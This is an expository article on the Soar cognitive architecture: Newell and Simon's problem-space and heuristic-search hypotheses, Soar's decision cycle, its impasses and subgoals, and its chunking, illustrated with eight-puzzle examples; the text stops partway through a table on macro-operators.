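# Soar, the problem-space hypothesis and the fate of general AI built on search

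## What is a problem space, and what did Newell claim about it?

Soar is a computer program meant to supply the fixed machinery of a general intelligence, a single set of memories and processes that could support any task a person can do. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began it in 1982. It grew out of an idea that Newell (1927–1992), a founder of artificial intelligence and an influential psychologist, had developed since the 1950s with Herbert Simon, his colleague in Pittsburgh. They held that solving a problem is a kind of search. The solver considers possible situations and actions, tries some of the actions, and stops on reaching a situation that meets the goal. In 1980 Newell proposed that all goal-directed thinking has this form, including practiced, routine thinking that doesn't seem to involve search.

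### States, operators and search

A *problem space* consists of *states*, which are the possible situations in a task, and *operators*, which are the actions that turn one state into another. The solver starts from an *initial state* and looks for a *desired state*. In a 1993 review of problem-solving research, the psychologist Anderson called the state probably the most basic term in Newell and Simon's scheme.

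Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, explain problem spaces with the eight puzzle, a three-by-three frame that holds eight numbered tiles and one empty square. Each arrangement of the tiles is a state, and the operators slide a neighboring tile into the empty square. The initial state is a scrambled board, and the desired state is a particular arrangement, such as the numbers in order. In chess, many positions count as checkmate, so the player needs a test for success instead of a single target state. In both cases the solver has only the current state, perhaps a few remembered ones, and the operators, and it must generate any other state by applying them.

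Search is hard because the number of possible move sequences grows quickly with their length. The eight puzzle's nine squares allow 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 arrangements. Sliding can reach half of them, or 181,440, because no series of slides can swap two tiles and leave everything else in place. A computer can easily list that many boards, but there are far more sequences of moves. The gap allows two moves from a corner, three from an edge and four from the center. At roughly three moves per board, there are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, sequences of ten moves and 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of twenty. Most of the longer sequences return to boards the solver has already seen, which it can detect if it remembers them. But most tasks have far more states than the eight puzzle, and for those tasks this growth is the main obstacle.

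*Heuristic search* uses knowledge of the task to decide which options to try first or leave out. Even a trivial rule against undoing the previous move cuts three options to two at every step after the first, which reduces the 3.5 billion sequences of twenty moves to about 1.6 million. A solver might also count the tiles that are in their final places and always choose the move that raises the count. This is hill climbing, which is a *weak method*, meaning a general search procedure that needs little knowledge of the task. It can be applied to any problem for which someone can supply a score, but it can get stuck, because on some boards the solver has to move a correctly placed tile out of the way before it can raise the count.

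### From the Logic Theorist to two hypotheses

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw built the first important program of this kind, the Logic Theorist, to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Its states were logical expressions, and its operators combined, changed or split them. It produced its first proof on 9 August 1956, according to *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), Laird and Rosenbloom's survey of Newell's career.

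In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) reported giving the program the first 52 theorems of the treatise's second chapter in order and letting it reuse whatever it had already proved. It proved 38 of them, about half of those in under a minute each. The main exhaustive procedure they could devise as an alternative would have needed hundreds or thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. They also tested the program on Theorem 2.12 with different theorems in memory. It proved the theorem in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems available, failed with only the axioms, and succeeded in fifteen minutes when they restored a single earlier theorem as a hint. The search procedure was the same in all three runs, so the differences came entirely from what the program had in memory.

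The Logic Theorist's methods applied only to logic. In 1957 the same three men began the General Problem Solver, which separated its problem-solving procedure from the description of any particular task. Its main procedure was *means-ends analysis*, which finds the most important difference between the current state and the goal, then chooses an operator that reduces it. Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of a traveler in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The largest difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and a commercial flight would reduce it. But the traveler has no ticket and is not at an airport, so getting a ticket and reaching the airport become subproblems. The program breaks down each of them in the same way until it reaches steps the traveler can take immediately, such as walking to the door.

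This was only partly general, because a programmer had to decide beforehand which actions existed and which features of the situation mattered (location and money, for example, but not the weather). The procedure was also too rigid. Newell and Simon recorded people thinking aloud while they solved puzzles, and found that many of their choices depended on small, separate pieces of knowledge about the current situation, with no comparison to the goal. To capture these, they turned to *productions*, which are if-then rules. A production fires when its conditions match *working memory*, the temporary store of facts about the current situation. One production for the eight puzzle might be "if a move would undo the last one, reject it." No master program has to call the rule, and a programmer can add another without rewriting the rest.

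Work on productions led Newell to the idea of a *cognitive architecture*, meaning the fixed memories and processes of a mind or program, as distinct from the knowledge it holds. He compared this to the distinction between hardware and software.

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture published in 1976, Newell and Simon put forward two hypotheses based on twenty years of such programs. One, the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis, reads: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is a machine that contains symbols and processes. The symbols are physical patterns that combine into larger expressions, and the processes create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, in the sense that it lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that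 depend on it. It can also stand for a process that the system can carry out. Ordinary general-purpose computers come very close to meeting this definition. "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" means that people could organize any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent.

The Heuristic Search Hypothesis describes how a physical symbol system solves problems. It holds that solutions take the form of symbol structures, and that the system "exercises its intelligence in problem solving by search", which Newell and Simon spell out as "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". They offered both this and the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis as empirical generalizations, comparable to the cell doctrine in biology, and accepted that the evidence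 might refute them.

Newell and Simon held that intelligence consists in extracting information from the problem space so that little search remains to be done. Chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches, while the strongest human players seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon's limiting case was the equation AX + B = CX + D. A competent solver subtracts CX from both sides, subtracts B, and divides by A − C. Each step turns one expression into another that is closer to the form "X = something", and the solver never tries an alternative. They still counted this as search, with a branching factor of one, though they conceded that it might look like an "unusual, even pathological" example. Newell's next proposal depends heavily on this example.

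### The hypothesis of 1980

The 1976 hypothesis covers problem solving, where the solver does not know at once what to do. In a chapter published in 1980, Newell extended the problem space to all symbolic goal-directed activity and called the result the Problem Space Hypothesis. Laird and colleagues later restated it, in a list of the hypotheses behind Soar, as the claim that problem spaces are "the fundamental organizational unit of all goal-directed behavior". On this view, a schoolchild doing long division is in a problem space just as much as someone stuck on a puzzle, but the child knows which operator to apply at each step. Laird and colleagues call this having complete search control, and they explain routine procedures entirely in terms of it.

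Newell presented the chapter as an explanation of the hypothesis and its implications, and did not try to weigh the evidence for and against it. Psychologists who studied behavior in laboratory tasks often expressed their theories as flow diagrams, with boxes for steps such as reading an item, comparing it with another and responding. Each diagram might fit its own task well, but Newell wanted to explain where it came from, since a volunteer who has just read the instructions is very unlikely to have had it in memory beforehand. He proposed that the diagram results from the combination of the person's problem space and the demands of the task.

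The Tower of Hanoi, the first of his two examples, shows how this could work. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The states are the legal arrangements and the operators are the legal moves. With three disks there are 27 states, and the shortest solution takes seven moves. Ruiz and Newell later described two strategies for the puzzle. In one, the player never moves the same disk twice in a row and never returns a disk to the peg it last left. In the other, the player makes it a goal to move the largest disk not yet in place, then sets subgoals to clear away whatever blocks it.

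Once the player has made the first move, the two prohibitions leave exactly one legal move at every step until the whole stack stands on a single peg. An observer would see a fixed routine in which the smallest disk and some other disk take turns, and could draw a flow diagram of it. But the player need not have stored that routine, because these two small pieces of search control, together with the rules of the puzzle, are enough to produce it.

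The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle, and the theory grew out of work on puzzles. Newell's second example was the syllogism, a task in which search is hard to see. Given the premises "some painters are gardeners" and "no gardeners are sailors", a person has to say what follows about painters and sailors. Most people answer within seconds, without moving anything or visibly trying alternatives. If all symbolic activity takes place in problem spaces, this reasoning must too, so the syllogism is a harder test of the hypothesis than another puzzle would be.

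A problem space for it could be set up as follows. A state is a partial picture of a group of people, with some of them marked as painters, gardeners or sailors. Operators add a person to the picture, add a mark, or read off a conclusion. The desired state contains a statement about painters and sailors that follows from the premises, in this case "some painters are not sailors". Someone who imagines only painters who garden may read off "no painters are sailors", which fits that picture but does not follow from the premises. This account at least gives a source for the mistake, but constructing the space cannot show whether people really build and inspect such pictures.

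### Three readings, and the charge of emptiness

It is possible to take the Problem Space Hypothesis in three ways, and its defenders have not always kept them apart.

The weakest reading treats problem spaces as a way to describe tasks. Nothing could refute this, because any computer program fits the description if we count the contents of its memory as the state and its instructions as the operators. A notation can still be more or less useful, and the choice of space sometimes matters a great deal. Newell and Simon discuss whether 31 tiles, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. Trying every arrangement would take far too long. But the missing corners have the same color, and every tile covers one square of each color, so the tiles can't cover the board. A good description makes the problem easy,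 but the notation doesn't help us find one.

The hypothesis can also be read much more strongly, as a claim that people doing a task actually represent states in their minds, consider operators and use knowledge to choose at each step. Evidence against this would be finding that practiced skills are fixed sequences, so that a person interrupted halfway has to start over, or carries on blindly after the situation has changed. That would favor stored procedures. If Newell was right, a person who lacks one piece of knowledge should search briefly at that step and then go on as before. Newell later assembled a good deal of human evidence on these questions.

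Finally, one can read the hypothesis as a design rule for machines, which is to formulate every task, even a routine one, as a problem space. Such a rule is better or worse than its rivals, and it would lose to a different organization that handled the same range of tasks with fewer resources or less help from programmers. The need for that help was a recognized problem from the start. In 1976, Newell and Simon wrote that how a system arrives at a suitable problem space was still on the frontier of research. Eleven years later, Laird and colleagues listed creating new task representations among the major things Soar could not yet do.

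If routine skill is search with complete control, then even a process with only one branch counts as search, and it is hard to say what would not. The checkerboard example raises the same worry. Newell and Simon show that a clever representation removes the search for a solution, then remark that the search may have moved to a space of possible representations. A theorist who can always relocate the search in this way can never be wrong. Beskin and Dietrich made a similar objection to Craig Kaplan and Simon's 1990 theory that sudden insight results from a search among representations. They argued that the theory was unfalsifiable and therefore of no use to the study of human problem solving. Much the same objection applies to Newell's chapter, although they were not criticizing it.

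The charge is correct about the descriptive reading, and it also undermines one argument for the psychological reading. Smooth performance of a routine is no evidence that the performer is using a problem space, because a stored procedure would produce the same behavior. When knowledge runs out, a fixed procedure that lacks a step stops or goes wrong, whereas a system organized around a problem space still has states and operators to try.

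An early Soar experiment shows that this difference is real, at least in a machine. Laird and colleagues describe a version of Soar that did part of the work of R1, a commercial program that configured computer orders. Without task-specific knowledge for choosing among operators, it needed 1,731 decisions to complete one small order. Adding two rules reduced this to 243, and adding eight more reduced it to 150. The states and operators stayed the same, so added knowledge alone moved the system from heavy search to nearly routine behavior. "Search with complete control" is therefore one end of a range that can be measured by counting decisions.

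It is much weaker evidence for the claim about minds, since a program can have this property whether or not people do. It also doesn't show that the design rule was the best one available. R1 did the job mostly by direct recognition, with as little search as possible, and a later, more extensive Soar version was still about 1.5 times slower than R1. When the rules pick out a single operator at every step, the system tries no alternatives, so "search" no longer means what it meant for the eight puzzle. A safer form of Newell's claim would be that problem spaces organize both routine and difficult activity, and that search in the ordinary sense begins only when the system's knowledge doesn't determine the next step.

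## How does Soar make any decision a matter for search?

At each step Soar must choose a problem space, a state or an operator. It first collects whatever its rules supply about that choice. If they single out one option, Soar takes it. Otherwise Soar makes the choice a goal with its own problem space, and searches that space for the missing information. The version that Laird and colleagues described in 1987 does this with a small fixed program of about 255 kilobytes of Lisp code.

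### Working memory

Soar stores all its long-term knowledge as productions. Its working memory holds everything about the current problem, and the central structure there is a stack of *contexts*. Each context has four slots, for a goal, a problem space, a state and an operator. When Soar starts on an eight puzzle, the stack holds one context, with the goal of solving the puzzle in its first slot and "undecided" in the other three. Each subgoal adds another context to the bottom of the stack.

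The slots hold only labels, and the details are in objects linked to those labels. A board is an object with nine links, each pairing a cell with a tile or the gap. A move changes two of these links. Working memory also holds *preferences*, which mark an option for a slot as acceptable, rejected, or better or worse than another.

Three parts of the program can alter working memory. Rules add facts and preferences, a fixed decision procedure fills and changes the slots, and a memory manager deletes material that belonged to finished goals. Because rules can only add, no rule can select an operator or erase a fact, so a programmer can add a rule about which move to choose without first checking how it fits with the others.

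### The decision cycle

Soar runs in cycles, each beginning with the *elaboration phase*. Every rule whose conditions match working memory fires in parallel (an ordinary computer simulates the parallelism). The facts these rules add may satisfy the conditions of more rules, which then fire in a second wave, and so on until nothing new fires. This usually takes fewer than ten waves, and Soar stops the phase if it reaches a preset limit, typically 100.

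Soar's rule language is a modified version of OPS5, an older language that picks a single matching rule to fire at each step, so that choosing a rule amounts to choosing what to do next. In Soar, the rules only contribute information, and once they have all finished, the decision procedure chooses what to do next.

The procedure reads nothing except the preferences and the stack. A preference can have one of seven values: acceptable, reject, best, better, indifferent, worse or worst. For a given slot, the procedure works as follows:

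1. It takes as candidates all objects that are acceptable and not rejected.
2. It removes every candidate that another one dominates, where x dominates y if x is better than y and y is not also better than x.
3. If a single candidate remains, or if all those remaining are indifferent to one another, it selects one. It keeps the current object if that is among them, and otherwise picks at random.

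In *Soar User's Manual*, Laird (1986) works through an example with four operators, A, B, C and D. A is acceptable and best. B is acceptable and better than A. C is best, but acceptable only in some other state. D is both acceptable and rejected. Soar eliminates C because nothing makes it acceptable in the current state, and D because rejection overrides acceptance. It then selects B over A, because a direct comparison outweighs a general mark of "best". Without the preference for B over A, it would select A. If A also lost its "best", the two would tie.

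The procedure contains no knowledge of any task. It uses only what the rules supply, so an excellent move that no rule proposes is not a candidate. It also allows contradictions, because rules written independently may rank A above B and B above A.

Soar's decision procedure starts at the top of the context stack and checks the problem space, then the state, then the operator, stopping at the first slot that needs a change. Changing a slot resets the slots below it and removes all lower contexts. In the eight-puzzle, Soar first selects the puzzle's problem space, then the starting board, then a move. Seven rules are enough to define the task. They set up the problem space and the starting and goal boards, recognize success, propose the legal moves and carry them out. With only these rules, Soar can solve the puzzle given enough time, but its search is unguided.

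### Impasses and the goals they create

When the preferences don't settle any slot, Soar has reached an *impasse*. There are four kinds.

| Impasse | What has happened | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Several candidates remain, and the preferences don't separate them | Evaluate the candidates and compare them |
| Conflict | The remaining candidates include some that are each better than the other | The same as for a tie |
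| No-change | Every slot keeps its current value | For an operator, look for a state in which it applies; for other slots, reject the next object up |
| Rejection | A rule has rejected the current choice, and no candidate remains | Reject the next object up |

Laird and colleagues had met few conflicts in practice and had little confidence in their way of handling them. Most impasses are ties or operator no-changes. An operator no-change means that Soar has selected an operator but no rule has produced a new state from it. The operator may not apply to the current state, may lack some detail, or may be too complicated for rules to carry out directly.

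Soar's task hierarchies come from complicated operators. One version of the computer-configuration program had 34 operators. Rules carried out 26 of them directly. The other eight, such as configuring a cabinet, each led to an impasse and then to a problem space with smaller operators. This looks like an ordinary breakdown of a task into subtasks, although the program contains no separate list of subtasks.

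Soar responds to every impasse by adding a context to the stack. The new context's goal records the kind of impasse, the slot where it arose, the candidates involved and the goal above. The context's problem space, state and operator start undecided, and Soar uses its ordinary decision cycle to choose them. If that leads to another impasse, Soar adds another context.

This scheme has two properties that are easy to confuse. *Universal subgoaling* means that any decision Soar can't make directly can become a goal. *Automatic subgoaling* means that goals arise only from impasses, and that the architecture creates them without needing a rule to do so. A system could have either property without the other. If its rules could create goals at any time, including goals about its own choices, it would have universal but not automatic subgoaling. A planner that opened a subgoal whenever an action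 didn't apply, but always chose between actions by a fixed formula, would have automatic but not universal subgoaling. In *The Soar Architecture*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1986) presented Soar as an architecture that implements universal subgoaling. A year later they called automatic subgoaling its most novel feature.

Many of Soar's subgoals concern its own choices, so it can solve problems about its own problem solving, to any number of levels. But not every decision is open to search. Soar can deliberate about which problem space, state or operator to select and how to produce one, but not about when to create or end a goal, what to delete from memory, or whether to learn. The architecture handles these, and Laird and colleagues say they are not "objects of volition" for Soar.

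Automatic subgoaling also means that Soar's rules can't create a goal directly. If a programmer wants Soar to put the first tile in place before dealing with the rest, they have to define "place the first tile" as an operator too complicated for rules to carry out. Soar then reaches an impasse and creates the goal in response. Laird and colleagues did this in one of their eight-puzzle experiments. It works, but it is a roundabout way to adopt a goal, which people seem to do all the time.

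*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a more recent version of Soar that differs in some ways from this account. In that version, the decision procedure selects only operators, there are three kinds of impasse, and an impasse leads to a "substate". Facts added during elaboration disappear when the conditions that produced them no longer hold.

### How goals end

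Soar doesn't need a rule to mark a subgoal as finished. In every cycle the decision procedure goes through the whole stack from the top, and as soon as new preferences settle a higher slot, Soar removes everything below it. Suppose two moves have tied and Soar is trying out the first. If the trial leads a rule to reject that move, only the second is left, and Soar selects it at the next decision without trying it.

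Constant checking of this kind is expensive in most systems that use goals. Here it is cheap, because the architecture created every goal and already has the links between them, and because in most cycles there are no new preferences to consider. When a subgoal ends, the memory manager deletes everything that only the subgoal was using. It keeps the results, meaning the facts and preferences linked to contexts that survive. (Soar can also store these results as a new rule, which is how it learns.)

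Soar's architecture doesn't classify the end of a subgoal as a success or a failure. A subgoal about how to carry out an operator might end because Soar has produced the new state or because a rule has rejected the operator. Either way, the choice in the goal above no longer depends on the subgoal.

### One eight-puzzle decision

Laird and colleagues follow a single decision in detail. The starting board and the goal are:

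```
start        goal
2 8 3        1 2 3
1 6 4        8 . 4
7 . 5        7 6 5
```

Three moves are possible. Tile 6 can move down into the gap, tile 5 can move left, or tile 7 can move right. Rules propose all three as acceptable, but no rule ranks them. The operator slot therefore has a tie, and Soar creates a subgoal to break it.

A default rule now proposes the *selection problem space*, which Soar uses to compare options. The rule gives this space a "worst" preference, so Soar will prefer any more specific space a programmer has supplied. A state in the selection space is a set of evaluations, initially empty. The only operator is "evaluate this object", and Soar creates one copy of it for each of the three moves.

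Soar selects the copy for moving tile 6 down. No rule can evaluate that move directly, so Soar reaches an operator no-change impasse and creates a second subgoal beneath the first. There, default rules rebuild the original situation, with the same problem space and board, and give the move being evaluated a "best" preference. Soar then makes the move and gets a new board.

A rule then scores the result +1 if the tile moved into its correct place, 0 if it was out of place both before and after, and −1 if it moved out of its correct place. Tile 6 has just moved to the middle of the bottom row, where it belongs, so the move scores +1. That completes the evaluation, and the second subgoal ends.

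Soar tries the other two moves in the same way. Tiles 5 and 7 are already where they belong, so moving either one scores −1. Further rules compare the scores and add preferences that make "down" better than "left" and "right", and make those two indifferent to each other. This breaks the tie, so the first subgoal ends too. Soar then selects "down" in the original context and actually makes the move.

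In the published trace, the first trial takes six decisions. Soar selects the evaluation, opens the subgoal, and then selects the problem space, the board, the move and the new board. At that rate the three trials take 18 decisions, and setting up the selection space takes another three. A single rule could have avoided all 21 by giving a "best" preference to any move that puts a tile into its final place. Laird and colleagues show a run with this rule, in which Soar selects "down" immediately.

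The next decision is harder. The gap is now in the center, so four moves are possible. Moving tile 4 or tile 6 scores −1, while moving tile 8 down or tile 1 right scores 0. Soar treats the two moves that score 0 as indifferent and picks one at random. But moving tile 8 leaves the board three moves from the goal, while moving tile 1 leaves it at least five moves away. They score the same because the score only records whether a tile is in place and ignores how far it still has to go. Soar made this decision by search, as designed, but the quality of its choice depended on the score someone had given it.

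### How weak methods emerge

Soar's behavior in this example is steepest-ascent hill climbing, which tries every available move and takes the one with the highest score. A conventional program would have a hill-climbing routine, probably alongside routines for other weak methods, and some way of choosing among them. Soar has no hill-climbing routine. It opened a separate subgoal to evaluate each move, and an observer can see the hill climbing only by comparing the boards it tried across those subgoals.

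In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell (1983) had proposed an organization in which the available knowledge of a task would by itself produce the appropriate kind of search. For hill climbing, Soar needs a way to score states and a rule that prefers operators leading to higher scores. If Soar instead has no score and can recognize only the finished puzzle, a trial can't end after one move. The new board brings another tie, which leads to another subgoal and another trial, so Soar follows a single line of moves deeper and deeper, as in depth-first search.

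When an opponent makes every second move, the appropriate method is *minimax*, in which a player assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the player, and picks the move that gives the best result against such replies. Laird's manual describes the rules that produce it in Soar. Each state records which side moves next and which side has just moved. A result that wins for the side about to move becomes a "best" preference, a loss becomes a "worst", and a draw makes the move indifferent. When a trial reaches a position where the opponent is to move, the possible replies tie and Soar opens a selection space for them. The same rules now favor the replies that win for the opponent, so Soar doesn't need separate knowledge about how the opponent chooses. Other rules pass a win back up to the move that led to it.

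"Emergence" may overstate what happened here. One preference rule is enough for hill climbing only because the default rules already open a selection space, rebuild the task and try each option, which is a good part of any look-ahead method. The rules for wins, losses and draws were clearly written with two-player games in mind. A programmer supplied the score, on which the quality of hill climbing mostly depends.

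Still, the independence of the rules is an advantage. A look-ahead search with a depth limit needs one rule that turns evaluations into preferences and another that enforces the limit. Soar behaves sensibly, though differently, with either rule alone. Soar also never has to commit to one method for a whole task. In the computer-configuration program, different weak methods appeared in different parts of the job. Laird and colleagues list more than two dozen methods produced in this way, mostly in earlier versions of Soar. Most were in a form that would work for any task with suitable knowledge, though a few, including a kind of analogy, had worked on only one task.

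### What stops endless subgoaling?

If any choice can become a goal, and pursuing a goal requires more choices, Soar could go on forever deciding how to decide. In the eight-puzzle example, once Soar has three moves to evaluate, it has to choose which to evaluate first. It has no knowledge of the puzzle that ranks the three evaluations, so they would tie, and the tie would open a selection space with three evaluations of evaluations, and so on. A default rule prevents this by making the evaluations indifferent to one another, so that Soar picks one.

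Another regress begins when no rule proposes a problem space for a subgoal. The subgoal then reaches its own impasse, which creates a further subgoal with no problem space. Default rules treat this as a sign that Soar cannot resolve the original impasse, and they reject the next object up in the stack, such as the operator that led to the impasse, so that Soar can try something else. If this continues up to the topmost goal, nothing is left to reject and Soar halts.

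If Soar has evaluated all the tied options and still can't separate them, a default rule makes them indifferent and Soar chooses one at random. Other default rules stop Soar from applying the same operator to the same state twice, and return it to the previous state when a rule rejects the current one.

Soar has 52 default rules. Laird and colleagues warn that without them or some substitute, Soar can fall into an infinitely deep series of impasses. The protection therefore comes from knowledge they supplied with the architecture, not from the architecture itself. A programmer can override any of the rules, and doing so carelessly could bring the regress back. The rules keep Soar from deliberating forever about which move to evaluate first, but they don't limit ordinary search, so a depth-first search through a large problem space can still take longer than anyone is willing to wait.

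### What the programmer has to supply

For each task, someone has to design the problem spaces, decide how to represent a state, and write the rules that propose and carry out operators. They also have to supply the starting state, a goal test, and any scores or other guidance. Laird and colleagues expected Soar to eventually acquire this knowledge from the outside world, but in the meantime they wrote it directly into production memory.

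These design choices are open even for the eight puzzle. The operators could be 24 specific moves, one for each direction between each pair of neighboring cells. Or there could be four, one for each direction a tile can slide, or a single general operator that moves any neighboring tile into the gap. All three describe the same puzzle, and Soar doesn't choose among them. Laird's manual says that Soar is meant to underlie an autonomous agent whose behavior follows from what it knows, but acknowledges that the manual itself takes a programmer's viewpoint, which is not the "true" one.

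Soar's reliance on problem spaces that someone has to provide limits the claim that any decision can be a matter for search. A subgoal can in principle construct a new problem space, but it needs another problem space to do this in, and someone has to provide that one too. In 1987 Soar could not acquire new tasks by itself or plan deliberately, and it did not yet interact with an external environment. Its eight puzzle existed only in working memory, where it could undo a trial move without consequence.

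### The eleven hypotheses

Laird and colleagues summed up the design as eleven hypotheses about an architecture for general intelligence:

1. *Physical symbol system:* general intelligence requires a symbolic system.
2. *Goal structure:* a symbolic system of goals controls behavior.
3. *Uniform elementary representation:* all declarative knowledge has one elementary form.
4. *Problem space:* problem spaces organize all goal-directed behavior.
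5. *Production system:* productions are the right form for all long-term knowledge.
6. *Universal subgoaling:* any decision can become a goal.
7. *Automatic subgoaling:* the architecture generates all goals, in response to impasses.
8. *Control knowledge:* any amount of knowledge, general or specific to the task, can bear on any decision.
9. *Weak methods:* these are the basic methods of intelligence.
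10. *Weak-method emergence:* weak methods arise directly from the system's use of its knowledge of the task.
11. *Uniform learning:* storing the results of subgoals as rules is the general mechanism of learning.

They thought that almost everyone building AI systems of any scope accepted the first two, about symbols and goals. They regarded the tenth, weak-method emergence, as unique to Soar. The other eight were familiar, at least in part, but other researchers rarely took them as far as Soar did. For example, many systems kept all their knowledge in productions, but they didn't learn, so they were no test of whether productions could also serve as a memory for facts.

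The evidence was broad but mostly shallow. By 1987 Soar had run on thirteen small puzzles and games, a handful of routine tasks such as syllogisms, and partial versions of three expert systems. Laird and colleagues conceded that its ability to do these tasks, once given the necessary knowledge, was not entirely surprising, since its mechanisms were variants of ones that had already worked elsewhere in AI. The results do show that one architecture can handle all these tasks uniformly. They give much less support to the claims in the list that use "all" or "any." Showing that every goal should come from an impasse, for example, would require comparing Soar with a similar system whose rules could also create goals directly, on the same tasks and with the same knowledge. The 1987 article reports no such comparison.

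## How does chunking turn the results of search into rules?

In the eight-puzzle example, Soar took 21 decisions to work out that tile 6 should move down. Without learning, it would repeat them every time it faced the same choice. *Chunking* prevents this. When a subgoal ends, Soar stores the result as a new production, called a chunk, whose conditions describe the facts that led to the result. If similar facts turn up later, the chunk fires during the elaboration phase and supplies the missing information, so the impasse doesn't occur.

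Chunking comes from psychology, where a chunk is a symbol that stands for a pattern of other symbols. Rosenbloom and Newell had used chunks to model how people get faster with practice, and the Soar group built a similar mechanism into Soar in early 1984. Steier, Laird and colleagues (1987) recall in *Varieties of Learning in Soar* that the group adopted, tentatively at first, the hypothesis that chunking was sufficient for all learning.

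In *Chunking in Soar* (1985), Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell wanted a mechanism that could improve Soar's performance on every task, draw on any available knowledge, improve every part of the system, and carry what it learned over to new situations. They could have combined several specialized mechanisms, as the psychologist John Anderson had combined six in his ACT* architecture, or had the system study its own performance and design improvements. They chose a single fixed mechanism that records experience because it was simpler, but they conceded that it was not obviously adequate.

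### The algorithm

Chunking works as follows:

1. *Record the rule firings.* Whenever a rule adds something to working memory during a subgoal, Soar records the facts that the rule matched and the facts that it added.
2. *Find the results.* When the subgoal ends, Soar picks out the facts and preferences that arose in the subgoal but belong to a higher context. These become the chunk's actions. If some results have no connection to the others, Soar builds a separate chunk for them.
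3. *Trace back.* Soar finds the rule firing that produced each result and looks at the facts it matched. Any that existed before the subgoal become conditions of the chunk. For any that arose during the subgoal, Soar finds the firings that produced them, and continues until it reaches facts that existed beforehand.
4. *Replace identifiers with variables.* Each object in working memory has an identifier, an arbitrary label that Soar generates when it creates the object. Soar replaces every identifier with a variable, and uses the same variable wherever the same identifier recurs. Constants, such as numbers and the name "eight-puzzle", stay as they are.
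5. *Store the chunk.* Soar puts the conditions in an order that makes them faster to match, and adds the chunk to its long-term memory.

An earlier version of chunking, which did not trace backward from the result, made a condition out of every fact that any rule had matched during the subgoal. These included facts that mattered only on failed paths, so many chunks were too specific. Tracing backward leaves those facts out.

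Soar has to replace identifiers with variables because most identifiers never occur again, and a chunk containing one of those would never fire. Different identifiers become different variables, which must match different objects. This sometimes makes a chunk too narrow, but never too broad.

*Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) describes an exception to this tracing in a later version of Soar. That version doesn't trace back through preferences that only rank the options, on the reasoning that a ranking affects how quickly Soar finds a result but not whether the result is correct. This exception later allowed Soar to memorize facts.

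### Why the tile's number drops out

Laird and colleagues show the chunk that Soar builds when it first tries moving tile 6 down. That move puts the tile in the bottom middle cell, where it belongs, so the result of the subgoal is a score of +1.

The scoring rule produced this result. It had matched the fact that the goal board has a certain tile in the bottom middle cell, which was in working memory before the subgoal. It had also matched the fact that the tile was now in that cell, which was true only of the new board, so Soar traces the new board back to the rule that made the move. That rule had matched the gap, the tile next to it, and the operator that slides the tile into the gap, all part of the original situation.

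The resulting chunk has about a dozen lines in Soar's notation. In English, it is roughly:

> If Soar is evaluating a move in the eight puzzle, and the move would slide a tile into the cell where the goal board has that tile, then give the move a score of 1.

The number 6 doesn't appear in the chunk. In working memory, tile 6 is an object with an arbitrary identifier and a link to its number. The scoring rule had to check that the tile that moved was the one the goal board has in that cell, and it could do this without matching the number because both boards contain links to the same object. Since no rule matched the number, the trace through the record of firings never reaches it. The positions of the other seven tiles are missing for the same reason. The two cells became variables, so the chunk applies anywhere on the board.

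When Soar builds a chunk, it leaves out whatever the rules didn't test while solving the problem. Laird and colleagues call this *implicit generalization*. Soar doesn't compare examples or consider which features matter, so a chunk's generality depends on how someone wrote those rules. If the scoring rule had tested for "tile 6 in the bottom middle cell", the 6 would be a constant in the chunk, and Soar would have to learn about the other tiles separately.

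Soar also builds chunks when the subgoal for the tie ends. These chunks compare the current board directly with the goal board and produce preferences among the moves, so next time Soar can choose without trying them out first.

### Practice on the eight puzzle

Laird and colleagues ran Soar on one eight-puzzle problem with and without chunking, and counted the states it examined. It examined 20 without chunking and 15 with it, because chunks from the first few moves applied to later ones. When they ran the problem again, Soar could select each move without searching and examined only 10.

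In a test of whether the chunks were useful on other problems, Soar started afresh and learned on a second problem with different starting, intermediate and goal boards. It then worked on the original problem with learning turned off and examined 16 states. Practice on the original problem had let Soar avoid 10 of the 20 states, and practice on the second problem let it avoid four of those 10. The test used only one pair of problems, so it shows that chunks can transfer but gives little evidence of how much they usually do.

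Chunking made Soar faster without improving its choices. The chunks preserved any faults in the scoring method that someone had given Soar. For example, after Soar compared two moves that both scored 0, the resulting chunk would make it treat them as equally good without trying them again.

### Macro-operators and the choice of representation

A harder test used Richard Korf's method for puzzles such as the eight puzzle and Rubik's cube, on which hill climbing gets stuck. The method learns *macro-operators*, sequences of moves that a system can treat as a single operator. In the eight puzzle, the solver puts the gap in its proper cell, then tile 1, then tile 2, and so on. Each macro-operator puts one more piece in place. It may disturb the earlier pieces along the way, but it returns them by the end.

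The solver needs one macro-operator for each wrong cell the next piece might occupy. The gap can be in any of eight wrong cells. Once it is in place, tile 1 can be in any of seven, then tile 2 in any of six, and so on down to two for tile 6. The last two tiles must then already be correct, because sliding can reach only half of all arrangements. This gives 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 35 macro-operators, enough to solve the puzzle from any of its 181,440 reachable boards.

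Soar learned this table using two problem spaces. One had operators such as "put the gap and tile 1 in place". Each of these led to an impasse and a search in the other space, which contained the ordinary moves. The search never examined the tiles that were not yet in place, so the chunks ignored them too. Each chunk selected a single move, which allowed different macro-operators to share chunks. The number of rules Soar needed for the whole table depended on how much sharing was possible:

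| Version | Rules for all 35 macro-operators |
|---|---|
| No sharing between macro-operators | 170 |
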